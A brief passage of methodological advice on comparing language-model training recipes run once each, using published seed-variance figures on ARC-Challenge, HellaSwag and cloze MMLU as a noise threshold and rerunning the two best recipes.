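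A team that can run each recipe only once can use the published seed figures as a minimum, ignoring any gap below about 2.2 points on ARC-Challenge or 0.6 on HellaSwag and cloze MMLU. It can then use its remaining compute to run the two best recipes a second time.
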